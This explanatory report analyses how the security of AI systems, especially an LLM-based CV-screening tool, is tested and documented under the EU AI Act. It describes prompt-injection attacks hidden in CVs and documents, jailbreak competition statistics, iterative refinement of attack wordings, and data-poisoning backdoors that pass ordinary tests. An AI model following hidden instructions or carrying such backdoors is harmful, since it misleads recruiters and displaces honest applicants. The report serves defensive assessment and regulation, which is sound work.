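A success rate also depends on what the tester counts. The largest public test of AI agents up to that point, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break rules in 44 simulated workplaces, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and just over 62,000 successes.

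That is a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. The average rate per session with a model was higher, at 12.7%, presumably because a participant could make several attempts in one session. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once, so the rate counted by rule was 100%. All three figures are correct, but a provider that wanted to look secure would publish the lowest, and a critic would quote the highest.

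For the CV tool, the success rate for each route of attack matters more than the average. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid the attack in material the agent had to read, such as a log file, but in only 5.7% when they gave it to the agent directly in the chat. Hidden text in a CV is the first kind of attack, so a provider that tested its tool mainly by typing attacks into a chat window would get a low success rate that does not reflect the risk from CVs.

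The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single attempt for each type of violation, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attempts, most failed on nearly all of them. The organisers had chosen attacks that already worked, so these figures are a poor guide to a beginner's chances and a better guide to what happens once working attacks circulate. Many of the attacks also worked on models other than their original target, especially models from the same developer. Even if nobody has attacked a small firm's CV tool, the firm can't assume the tool is safe, since attackers may have practised on the underlying model.

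### What AI companies publish

For each major model, large AI developers publish a *system card* that describes the tests they ran. Some of Anthropic's cards report prompt injection results by number of attempts, which is closer to what a security file needs than a single percentage.

The figures below come from press accounts of those cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. The technology news site VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the Japanese site TechFeed reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

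| Model and test | Success rate, one attempt | Success rate, several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, external test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.6 writing code | 0% | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8, newer external test | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 attempts |
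| Opus 5, newer external test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 attempts |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in one setting, but attempts usually succeeded in another. A provider therefore can't copy a favourable figure from a developer's system card into its own file, because its product may use the model in a setting the developer tested separately or not at all.

A provider also has to measure the success rate at the number of attempts it cares about, because it can't calculate that rate from the result of a single attempt. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had independently had a 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, not 63%. The most likely explanation is that some test scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard, so repeated attempts achieved little in the hard ones. The simple formula overstates the risk when scenarios vary like this, and understates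 it when the attacker learns from each failure.

The newer external test covers 28 scenarios. According to TechFeed, it replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition because Claude models had nearly reached a perfect score. That is a large improvement in about a year, and it continued after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external test. But in a further Gray Swan competition on hidden instructions, with more than 272,000 attempts, no model withstood every attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones when attacks came through tools and outside content.

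Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.3%, so the same attacker could still succeed in up to about one browser task in 43 if the scenarios were a random sample of such tasks. Testers usually choose scenarios by hand, though, so the bound is only a rough guide.

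Repeated attempts can also make a test look bigger than it is. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment, and each published success rate is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Improved safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. If the 1.4% came from 2,700 attempts, there were about 38 successes in a test of perhaps 27 environments. All 38 could have happened in one badly protected environment, or every environment could have failed at least once. Treating the 2,700 attempts as independent would give a 95% range of about 1.0% to 1.9%, but the real uncertainty is probably much larger because the test would have covered only about 27 environments.

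### A poisoned model can pass every ordinary test

An attacker can use data poisoning to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The system can then fail nearly every time the attacker uses the trigger but never for ordinary users. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many doctored documents are needed to plant a backdoor.

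Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created this backdoor in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

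The researchers found the same pattern when they gave finished models additional training, which is how a small firm would usually adapt a general model to CVs. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, but slowly. The backdoors were fairly simple and the models were much smaller than today's largest, so the number 250 may not carry over. It is still useful for a provider to know that the number of poisoned records matters more than their percentage. Limiting any one source to 1% of the training records may not protect a firm, because that source could still supply 10,000 records out of a million.

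Ordinary testing won't find such a backdoor. Suppose a poisoned CV tool ranks any application containing a certain code word first. The provider could test a million normal CVs without seeing anything odd, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.0003%, but an attacker who knows the word would succeed almost every time. A clean test on ordinary inputs is therefore no evidence about poisoning. Better evidence would be a record of where the training data came from and a poisoning resistance test showing how many doctored records it took to change the rankings.

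### A guarantee that adaptation can't break

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the problem of the adaptive attacker for some systems. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the version described here. Like the formal proofs available for small neural networks, this proof covers every input within a stated distance of a given one, but the method also works for large networks.

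The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all and returns the most common label. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the original image can't overturn the result. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still overlap so much that most of the votes have to stay the same. The distance within which the label is certain not to change is:

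*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the lowest plausible probability of the most common label, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the highest plausible probability of the second most common label. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If the surgical robot's classifier, with *σ* = 0.5, labels at least 99% of noisy copies "blood vessel" and at most 1% "no vessel", the two values of Φ<sup>−1</sup> are 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is about 1.16. No attack within that distance can change the label. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. An attack has a distance of 1 if it changes one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

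The provider still estimates the probabilities by sampling, much as in a clean attack test. Sampling works here because the provider chooses the noise and so knows the samples come from the right distribution. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 49% of test images received both the correct label and a certificate for a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3.0, the share fell to 12%, and the stronger noise needed for that distance also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%, a loss few surgeons would accept. Each certificate also covers only one image, so a provider can report the share of its test images that received one, but can only estimate the share for images from the next operation.

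Smoothing is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A provider could delete or swap words at random instead. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that protect against other kinds of changes, as well as a series of negative results about smoothing. But a certificate for up to three changed words would not cover a hundred words of hidden white text. It would also be the wrong guarantee when a single added "never" reverses the meaning of a sentence, because the tool's score should then change. A provider could reasonably use smoothing for a camera, but for a CV tool it will have to rely on measured success rates.

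### False precision, or useful evidence?

Attack success rates arguably do more harm than good in a compliance file. A figure like 1.4% describes how the product fared against one particular attacker, but it looks like a property of the product itself, such as its weight. Nasr and colleagues warn that defending successfully against a fixed list of attacks gives "a false sense of security", and that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

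Comparing results from different tests can be badly misleading. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, while Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attempts against one of its browser agents succeeded before safeguards came into play. Anthropic's test was harder. As another VentureBeat article explains, it used an attacker that adapted to the model in 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used known attacks on one type of input. A reader who didn't know this might take OpenAI's score to mean that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, and conclude that its model was more than eight times as secure.

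A provider that tests its own system can lower the reported attack success rate by improving the product's security or by using a weaker attacker in the test. This is a serious problem because using a weaker attacker is easier.

The objection is strongest against a bare percentage. If the provider describes the attacker and reports the number of attempts and the uncertainty, the rate supports several conclusions that a list of security measures can't support. Anthropic ran the same kind of attacker against Opus 4.5 with and without its improved safeguards, so the fall from 8.0% to 1.4% is decent evidence that the safeguards helped. A high rate is informative even without statistics, because it proves that the weakness exists. Article 9's rule on testing also calls for numbers of this kind.

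On balance, an authority is better off having the rates, provided it treats them as test results and not as forecasts. The lower the rate, the more suspicion it deserves, and zero deserves the most. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts had been independent, the formula would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison accepted that such attacks had become much harder, but still advised against using a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. That seems right, since the 6,000 failures are good evidence about attackers like those who tried but only weak evidence about more skilled ones.

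### What the report has to state

Clause 11 of the draft cybersecurity standard has a heading for what the attacker is assumed to know. To make a success rate usable, a report needs rather more than that:

- the version of the system, its settings and the safeguards that were active, along with the date of the test;
- what the attacker was trying to achieve, what counted as a success, and whether a person or a program judged it, since attackers can fool automated judges too;
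- what the attacker knew about the defences, and what feedback came back after each attempt;
- the attacker's budget, in attempts per target, computing power and working hours, and whether the attacker could adapt;
- where the attacks came from, and how many different attacks and scenarios the test included;
- the number of successes and the number of attempts, both per attempt and per target, with results for one attempt and for many;
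- the range of uncertainty, calculated in a way that allows for repeated attempts on the same target;
- the limit that the provider set before the test, and the reason for it;
- the attacks and uses that the test left out.

A test report can include all of this and still be short. For the 300 CVs, a provider could write that each contained a different hidden instruction from a published list, that none received a higher rating, and that the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 1% for instructions of that kind. The provider would also have to say that the testers did not revise the instructions after they failed, so the test sets no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who does.

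## Does the documentation stay accurate when the system and the attacks change?

A test report describes one version of a system on one date, but a CV-screening tool may stay in use for years. In that time the provider may retrain it, the company behind its language model may replace the model, and applicants may find a better way to hide instructions in their CVs. Any of these changes can make the reported attack success rate out of date.

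The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, sets no deadline for updates and doesn't list events that require them. But an outdated test can't demonstrate compliance, so the provider has to correct the documentation regardless of why the test is outdated. The provider's other duties depend on what changed.

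| Duty | Provider changes the system | Supplier changes a part of it | Attackers find something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the file up to date (Article 11) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the file's security claims no longer hold |
| Describe planned changes (Annex IV, 2(f)) | Yes | Yes, if the provider plans for them | No |
| Record changes (Annex IV, 6) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| New conformity assessment (Article 43) | If the change is substantial | If the change is substantial | No |
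| Supplier's help (Article 25) | As the contract provides | As the contract provides | As the contract provides |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report (Article 73) | Only after serious harm | Only after serious harm | Only after serious harm |

### Changes by the provider

Annex IV requires the file to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. Point 6 also requires a description of "relevant changes made by the provider" over the system's life. An authority should therefore be able to tell which version a test report describes. The provider has to record a new input filter, but presumably not a cosmetic change.

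After a *substantial modification*, a system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no more copies and only an existing customer uses it. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

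CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, applies this definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) to the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The retailer then becomes the provider and takes on the documentation duty. It is much less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off using a control the vendor supplied.

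Those smaller changes can affect security. Retraining adds any doctored records that arrived during the year to the training data. A lower cut-off reduces how much a hidden instruction must raise an applicant's score to win an interview.

It is also uncertain whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. A better filter literally "affects" compliance, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* goes further than the definition by including any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. But according to CERRE's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, a modification is substantial only if, among other things, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. That is the better reading for security fixes, because otherwise the law would discourage them. Under the Blue Guide, the provider also doesn't have to repeat tests on anything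 the modification doesn't affect.

A provider can avoid reassessment by planning a change in advance. The definition of substantial modification leaves out planned changes, and Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that keep learning after sale, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to explain how the system will stay compliant.

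CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan to retrain every quarter, and to release the result only if fewer than 2% of test attacks succeed, limits the changes it covers, while a plan to "improve the model from time to time" would cover almost anything. Under internal control, nobody outside the company would see the second plan before the system is sold, although an authority could later reject it as too vague for point 2(f).

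### Changes by a supplier

Point 6 of Annex IV covers changes "made by the provider", so read literally, it omits changes made by a supplier. The provider must still record them, because other parts of the Annex cover software versions and third-party models, and Article 11 requires that information to be kept up to date.

It is harder to find out that a supplier has changed its model. Article 25, which requires a written agreement with the supplier, doesn't mention notice of new versions. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on the model. This is useful, but it doesn't give them advance warning. A small firm should ask for a notice period, a fixed version it can keep using, and prompt notice of any weakness the supplier finds, though a large model developer may not agree.

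A system's performance can also change because its inputs change. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch them afterwards, with alarms that depend on the first system's score. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the change does not count as a substantial modification. The second system now receives scores unlike those its provider validated it on, and may get worse at spotting patients in trouble, although nobody has changed it. Monitoring is the duty most likely to catch this. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must cover interaction with other AI systems "where relevant".

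### A supplier replaces the language model

Suppose the CV tool sends applications to a model hosted on the supplier's computers. The file contains a test of version 4 of the model in which none of 300 CVs with hidden instructions got a better rating. The provider's limit for these attacks is a 2% success rate. In March 2028 the supplier announces version 5 and gives customers 60 days before it switches off version 4.

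The provider runs the same 300 CVs on version 5, and 12 of them (4%) get a better rating. The 95% range is roughly 2% to 7%, so the tool fails with the new model. The provider adds a step that strips out invisible text, then tests the tool on 300 new instructions, because the step might work only against the old ones. One instruction, in tiny grey print, succeeds, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6%. The provider also has to repeat its accuracy and robustness tests, since version 5 may rank honest CVs differently.

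If the original plan covered new versions of the model, with these tests and this limit, the switch isn't a substantial modification. Without such a plan, it's unclear whether it is one. The provider could argue that the switch didn't affect compliance, because the tool it sells complied both before and after. An authority could answer that the new model failed until the provider changed the tool around it, and that if a new operating system can count as a substantial modification, a new language model surely can.

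The cautious course is to reassess. For a CV tool this means internal control, and most of the work is testing that the provider needed to do anyway. Reassessment could be much harder for a biometric system that needs a notified body, because it might take longer than the 60 days. The switch also matters for a tool that is exempt from the Act's requirements because it went on sale before December 2027. A significant change in design ends that exemption, and under Recital 177 such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

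The provider should keep the old test report, since the tool used version 4 to assess everyone who applied in February. If one of those applicants complains, the report may be the best remaining evidence, because an authority can't test a model that the supplier has switched off.

A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. The provider can check for this by running the same 300 CVs every day, which costs about €1,100 a year at one cent per CV. If the attempts are independent, the first day's run would almost certainly detect a jump in the success rate from near zero to 4%, and would have a 78% chance of detecting a rise to 0.5%.

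### A new attack on an unchanged system

Now suppose the supplier changes nothing, but a researcher publishes a way of wording a cover letter that fools the tool more than half the time. The attack success rate of under 2% in the file is now badly misleading, but because the system is the same, there is no substantial modification, no new conformity assessment and nothing to record under point 6.

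Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. Systems assessed under internal control have no certificate, so they lack even this infrequent check.

The rules on modification can even favour a provider that leaves its model vulnerable to the new wording, because retraining the model to resist it might count as a substantial modification and doing nothing never does.

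The provider must also monitor the system after sale and evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Article 9 requires the provider to use the results in risk management. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

Article 15 requires consistent cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, so the duty to stay resilient seems to continue after the tool goes on sale, although nobody has to recheck the system on a particular date. A provider might object that the tool met the state of the art when it went on sale, which is the date EU product law generally uses to judge a product. But "continuous compliance" would mean little if only that date counted.

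A monitoring plan that tracks only accuracy can miss an attack. Suppose the tool reads 50,000 applications a year and 100 of them contain an instruction that successfully manipulates it. Even if all 100 get the wrong rating, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation, and the recruiter sees only a few more candidates rated as strong. The plan therefore also needs to cover suspicious files and published security research. Article 72 permits data from "other sources" but doesn't expressly require the provider to follow such research.

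Attackers can also change their behaviour within months without inventing new kinds of attack. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Because it was also describing attacks on organisations in general, its report is only weak evidence that new kinds of attack on AI appear every few months.

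A risk assessment can become outdated simply because attackers try more often, since more attempts make at least one success more likely. A provider that assumed ten attempts a year and now faces 100 would need to revise its assessment, even though its test result was still correct.

### Who hears about it

An authority may never hear about a new attack, because Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report only serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread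 across member states.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require a report of interference with fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and "on a large scale". A recruitment tool that excludes people because of their ethnicity would qualify. A single applicant using white text to win an interview almost certainly would not, nor would a researcher's demonstration that harmed nobody.

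The draft also treats a system as malfunctioning if it fails to deliver the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the documentation gives an attack success rate of 1% and attackers reach 50%, an authority can compare the two figures directly. If it only describes the tool as "highly secure", the authority has much less to compare against, which gives providers a reason to keep the documentation vague.

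After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft counts software updates and changes to log files among such alterations. A provider under attack can still repair its tool quickly, since it only has to notify the authorities first. If the tool runs on a hosted model, though, the model's supplier may replace the evidence without knowing that anyone needs it.

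The Cyber Resilience Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no one has suffered serious harm. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Hidden instructions that work against an installed CV tool could well fall under this rule. If the same tool runs only in a browser, the Act usually doesn't apply, and the authorities may not be told about the attack.

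### Guidance on when to reassess and retest

According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. The draft guidelines published in May cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). No guidelines on substantial modification appear to have been published by December.

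CERRE wants them to include lists of changes that do and don't count, like the existing lists for medical device software. It also recommends borrowing the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which is to check whether an update creates new routes for attack or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. This method would suit AI security well and would help with the replaced language model, but not with the new cover letter, because it applies only when somebody updates the product.

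Guidance on monitoring is also late. The original law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with non-binding guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider of a new CV tool must finish the plan before selling the tool. If the Commission publishes the template on the deadline, providers will have it for three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

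The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a short clause on when to test, called "Life cycle triggers". The title suggests events such as retraining or a new release, and the clause would be considerably better if it also covered newly published attacks. The draft's heading on the "evolution of threats" is in an annex that contains only guidance.

A duty to track new attacks might fit better in the draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for enquiry in May. It has a clause on collecting, reviewing and acting on information from before and after sale. Under ETSI's finished standard, as described in Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations should reassess security after major updates, but this also leaves out systems that stay the same while attacks change.

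### Continuous testing and assurance cases

Buscemi and colleagues read the Act as requiring continuous monitoring and evaluation after deployment, because a certificate describes a system at only one moment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee AI agents.

Continuous testing would help with both problems, but its cost is easy to underestimate. The daily run of 300 CVs is cheap and detects changes in the model, but it can't detect a new attack until somebody adds that attack to the test. An engineer who spends one day a week reading security research, writing new attacks and checking the results, at €500 a day, costs about €25,000 a year, more than 20 times the computing bill. A large provider could easily afford this, while a start-up might reasonably prefer to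 share a test service with other firms.

An *assurance case* helps a provider see which parts of the file are out of date. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure, with every claim tied to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers use such arguments in aviation, rail and nuclear power. For the CV tool, the main claim might be that applicants gain little by manipulating it. This could depend on a narrower claim that hidden instructions rarely work, which depends on the March test and on the tool still running version 5. When the tool moves to version 6, the provider can see which claims are no longer supported. A file that follows the order of Annex IV may scatter the same facts over half a dozen points.

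The method can also produce excessive paperwork and false confidence, because whoever writes the argument usually wants it to succeed. Fourteen people died when a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

A full assurance case is probably worth the effort for a surgical robot, whose manufacturer has to analyse safety in detail anyway. For a small firm's CV tool, a few pages listing each security claim, its evidence, its assumptions and the date of the next review would bring most of the benefit. The Act requires neither, and neither would cover new attacks unless someone looked for them.

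The Commission could encourage that search with little effort by including three questions in the monitoring template: which sources of new attacks the provider follows, how soon it retests when a relevant attack appears, and what result would make it switch the tool off. The template won't be binding, but if a provider answers these questions, its answers become part of the technical documentation, and an authority can later check whether the provider did what it wrote.

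## What would the security documentation of a CV-screening system contain, and who would check it?

The product and test results in this section are invented. A firm with 40 employees and a yearly turnover of €5 million plans to sell employers a tool that ranks job applications, starting in December 2027. Applicants upload a CV through the employer's website. The tool extracts the text and sends it, with the job advertisement and scoring instructions, to a language model that another company hosts. The model returns scores for skills, experience and education, and the firm's own small ranking program combines them. A typical vacancy attracts 100 applicants, and the recruiter reads the top 20. Every three months the firm retrains the ranking program on its customers' records of whom they hired.

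Software that filters job applications is high-risk under Annex III, so the firm that makes it needs technical documentation. The firm can't yet rely on a harmonised standard for security, and it probably can't rely on the Cyber Resilience Act either, because employers use the tool in a browser.

The firm could start with *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions for this kind of product. Researchers in Pisa wrote it with the compliance and software teams of a partner bank. One question is about white text in CVs. Another asks which numerical indicator and threshold the provider used to decide that its cybersecurity was appropriate, and why. The toolkit has not yet been tested in user studies, so nobody knows yet whether answering the questions improves the documentation.

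### What needs protecting, and who can reach it

The firm's main assets are the applicants' CVs, the hiring records, the scoring instructions and the ranking program. For each, the file should describe who can read or change it.

An applicant writes part of the language model's input. The weak point is the step that extracts text from the CV, because the model can receive text that differs from the page a recruiter sees. Staff at an employer can alter the hiring records and thereby change the next version of the ranking program. The company that hosts the language model receives every CV and can change the model.

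The firm knows least about that model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that the developer of a general-purpose model only has to give high-level information to the companies that build on it, while the fuller description of its training is for the AI Office and national authorities. The firm therefore can't document how the developer trained the model to resist hidden instructions, or rule out that somebody poisoned it. It should say so in the file and describe what it does instead, such as using a fixed version of the model, testing that version and having a contract that requires notice of known weaknesses.

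### Threats and measures

| Threat | Main measures | Test result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV | Remove text that is invisible on the page; alert the recruiter | 6 of 400 CVs with hidden instructions reached the top 20 because of them | Someone who can study the tool may find a better wording |
| Poisoned hiring records | Limit the number of records from any one employer; compare each new ranking program with the last | 200 doctored records moved graduates of one college up by two places on average | Several employers acting together could get around the limit |
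| Leaked applicant data | Send the model one CV at a time, without name or address | None of 500 attempts revealed another applicant's data | The model's host keeps each request for 30 days |

The measure against leaks is the easiest to justify. A hidden instruction can't make the model reveal another applicant's CV if the model never received that CV, and an assessor can confirm from the program code that the model doesn't receive other applicants' CVs. The measure against hidden text needs much more evidence.

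*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. In more than 90% of these CVs, the hidden text contained no instructions, only lists of skills, invented experience or other professional content. Applicants were already using this trick before language models screened CVs. Testing only hidden instructions would therefore miss the more common attack, so this firm needs a second test with hidden keywords.

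The choice of filter matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden text. PromptGuard found five of these and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 CVs without hidden text. These detectors look for instructions, which few of the CVs contained, so the result doesn't show that they are useless elsewhere, but it doesn't support buying one for this tool.

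The researchers got better results by examining the page itself. One of their methods searches for text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, then uses a language model to check whether it looks like manipulation. This method costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. It flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs, and the researchers estimate that 86% of those flags were correct.

At that rate the firm would flag about 128 of 10,000 applicants, and about 18 of them would have done nothing wrong. Typical false alarms came from decorative text or traces left by a file converter. If the tool rejected flagged CVs automatically, the security measure would threaten the rights that the Act protects. The firm therefore removes the hidden text, scores the rest of the CV and leaves the decision to the recruiter.

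### One test in full

The testers choose 400 CVs that normally rank just outside the top 20. They add a different hidden instruction to each CV and have the system rank the altered CV against 99 ordinary ones for the same job. An attack succeeds only if the altered CV reaches the top 20 and the clean version does not.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) supports this design. In its experiments, manipulation worked best when candidates had similar qualifications and few of them tried it. When qualifications varied more, the effect was smaller on average, but a less qualified candidate near the cut-off sometimes overtook a better one. A test that used only very weak CVs, or put 50 manipulated ones in the same pool, could therefore make the tool look safer than it is.

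The comparison with a clean version is just as important, because without it the testers might credit an attack for a place the applicant would have won anyway. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses a similar rule, counting an attack as successful if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the clean CV, the verdict improves to the best category, or the model follows the instruction.

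The results in Barach's paper are much less useful to the firm. Marking off the CV as data stopped every attack, but the "model" in the experiment was a simulation that checked for instructions only outside the marked area. A real language model might also follow instructions inside it.

In the firm's test, 6 of the 400 altered CVs reach the top 20, a success rate of 1.5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%. When the testers resubmit the clean CVs, one reaches the top 20 by chance. One of the six successes may therefore be luck too, but the firm counts all six.

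Whether the tool passes depends on how the firm worded its limit. The tool would pass a 2% limit on the observed rate but fail a 2% limit on the upper bound. To meet the second limit at the same success rate, the firm would need more than 2,000 test CVs. The firm had decided a month earlier that the upper bound must stay below 3%, so the tool passes, but a seventh success would have raised the bound to 3.3%.

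### If 200 of 10,000 applicants try it

Suppose 10,000 people a year apply through the tool and 200 of them hide instructions in their CVs. At a success rate of 1.5%, an average of three will reach a shortlist they would otherwise have missed. At the upper bound, about six will. Even at 1.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

The 10,000 applicants compete for 2,000 shortlist places, and three to six of those places are a very small share. But each one displaces an honest applicant, who will probably never find out.

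Two hundred is a cautious assumption. The figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 4 to 11 CVs with hidden instructions per 10,000. However, the researchers checked by hand only 100 of the CVs that both of their methods had cleared. They found no hidden text in those 100, but up to 3% of the cleared CVs could still contain some.

The estimate of three to six could also be wrong because of how the firm tested. It is probably too high for applicants who rank far below the cut-off, since the test used CVs close to it. It is too low if someone shares a wording that works. In a separate exercise, two testers with a subscription revised their instructions after every result, and within two days they found a wording that lifted 9 of 20 CVs into the top 20. If 200 applicants had copied it, about 90 might have succeeded. The firm has blocked that wording, but anyone with a subscription might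 find another in about the same time.

Each manipulator would gain less if the trick became popular, but that wouldn't help an honest applicant in the same pool. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, the benefit collapsed once many candidates for the same job used the trick, presumably because they were then competing with each other.

### What recruiters need to know

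The firm accepts the remaining risk because a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV before inviting anyone. This is a decent reason only if recruiters know what to look for, so the instructions for use should contain something like this:

- Open the original page of each shortlisted CV and compare it with the text that the tool scored.
- Read flagged CVs as usual. A flag can come from a decorative heading or a converted file, so it isn't a reason to reject anyone.
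- In tests, 1.5% of CVs with hidden instructions reached a shortlist that they would otherwise have missed. The true rate for such attacks could be nearly 3%.
- The tests covered CVs in English and German only.

The recruiter's check may expose a manipulated CV in the top 20, but the applicant in 21st place still misses out unless the recruiter then reads one more CV.

The firm also has to register the tool in a public EU database and include an electronic copy of these instructions, so the instructions should not contain the wordings that worked.

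### A thin entry and a useful one

The firm could arguably satisfy the wording of point 2(h) in the European Commission's copy of Annex IV with an entry like this one, with a signed test report attached:

> The system protects applicant data with encryption and role-based access. An industry-standard detector screens all uploaded documents for prompt injection. Independent specialists tested the system before release and confirmed that it met the company's security requirements. The company reviews its security measures regularly.

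Every sentence in the entry could be true even if almost any applicant could manipulate the tool. The detector might find only 5 of every 100 hidden texts, and the company's security requirements might allow half of all attacks to succeed. The entry probably wouldn't satisfy Article 11, which requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance, but someone would have to read it and object.

A more useful entry on the same subject might read:

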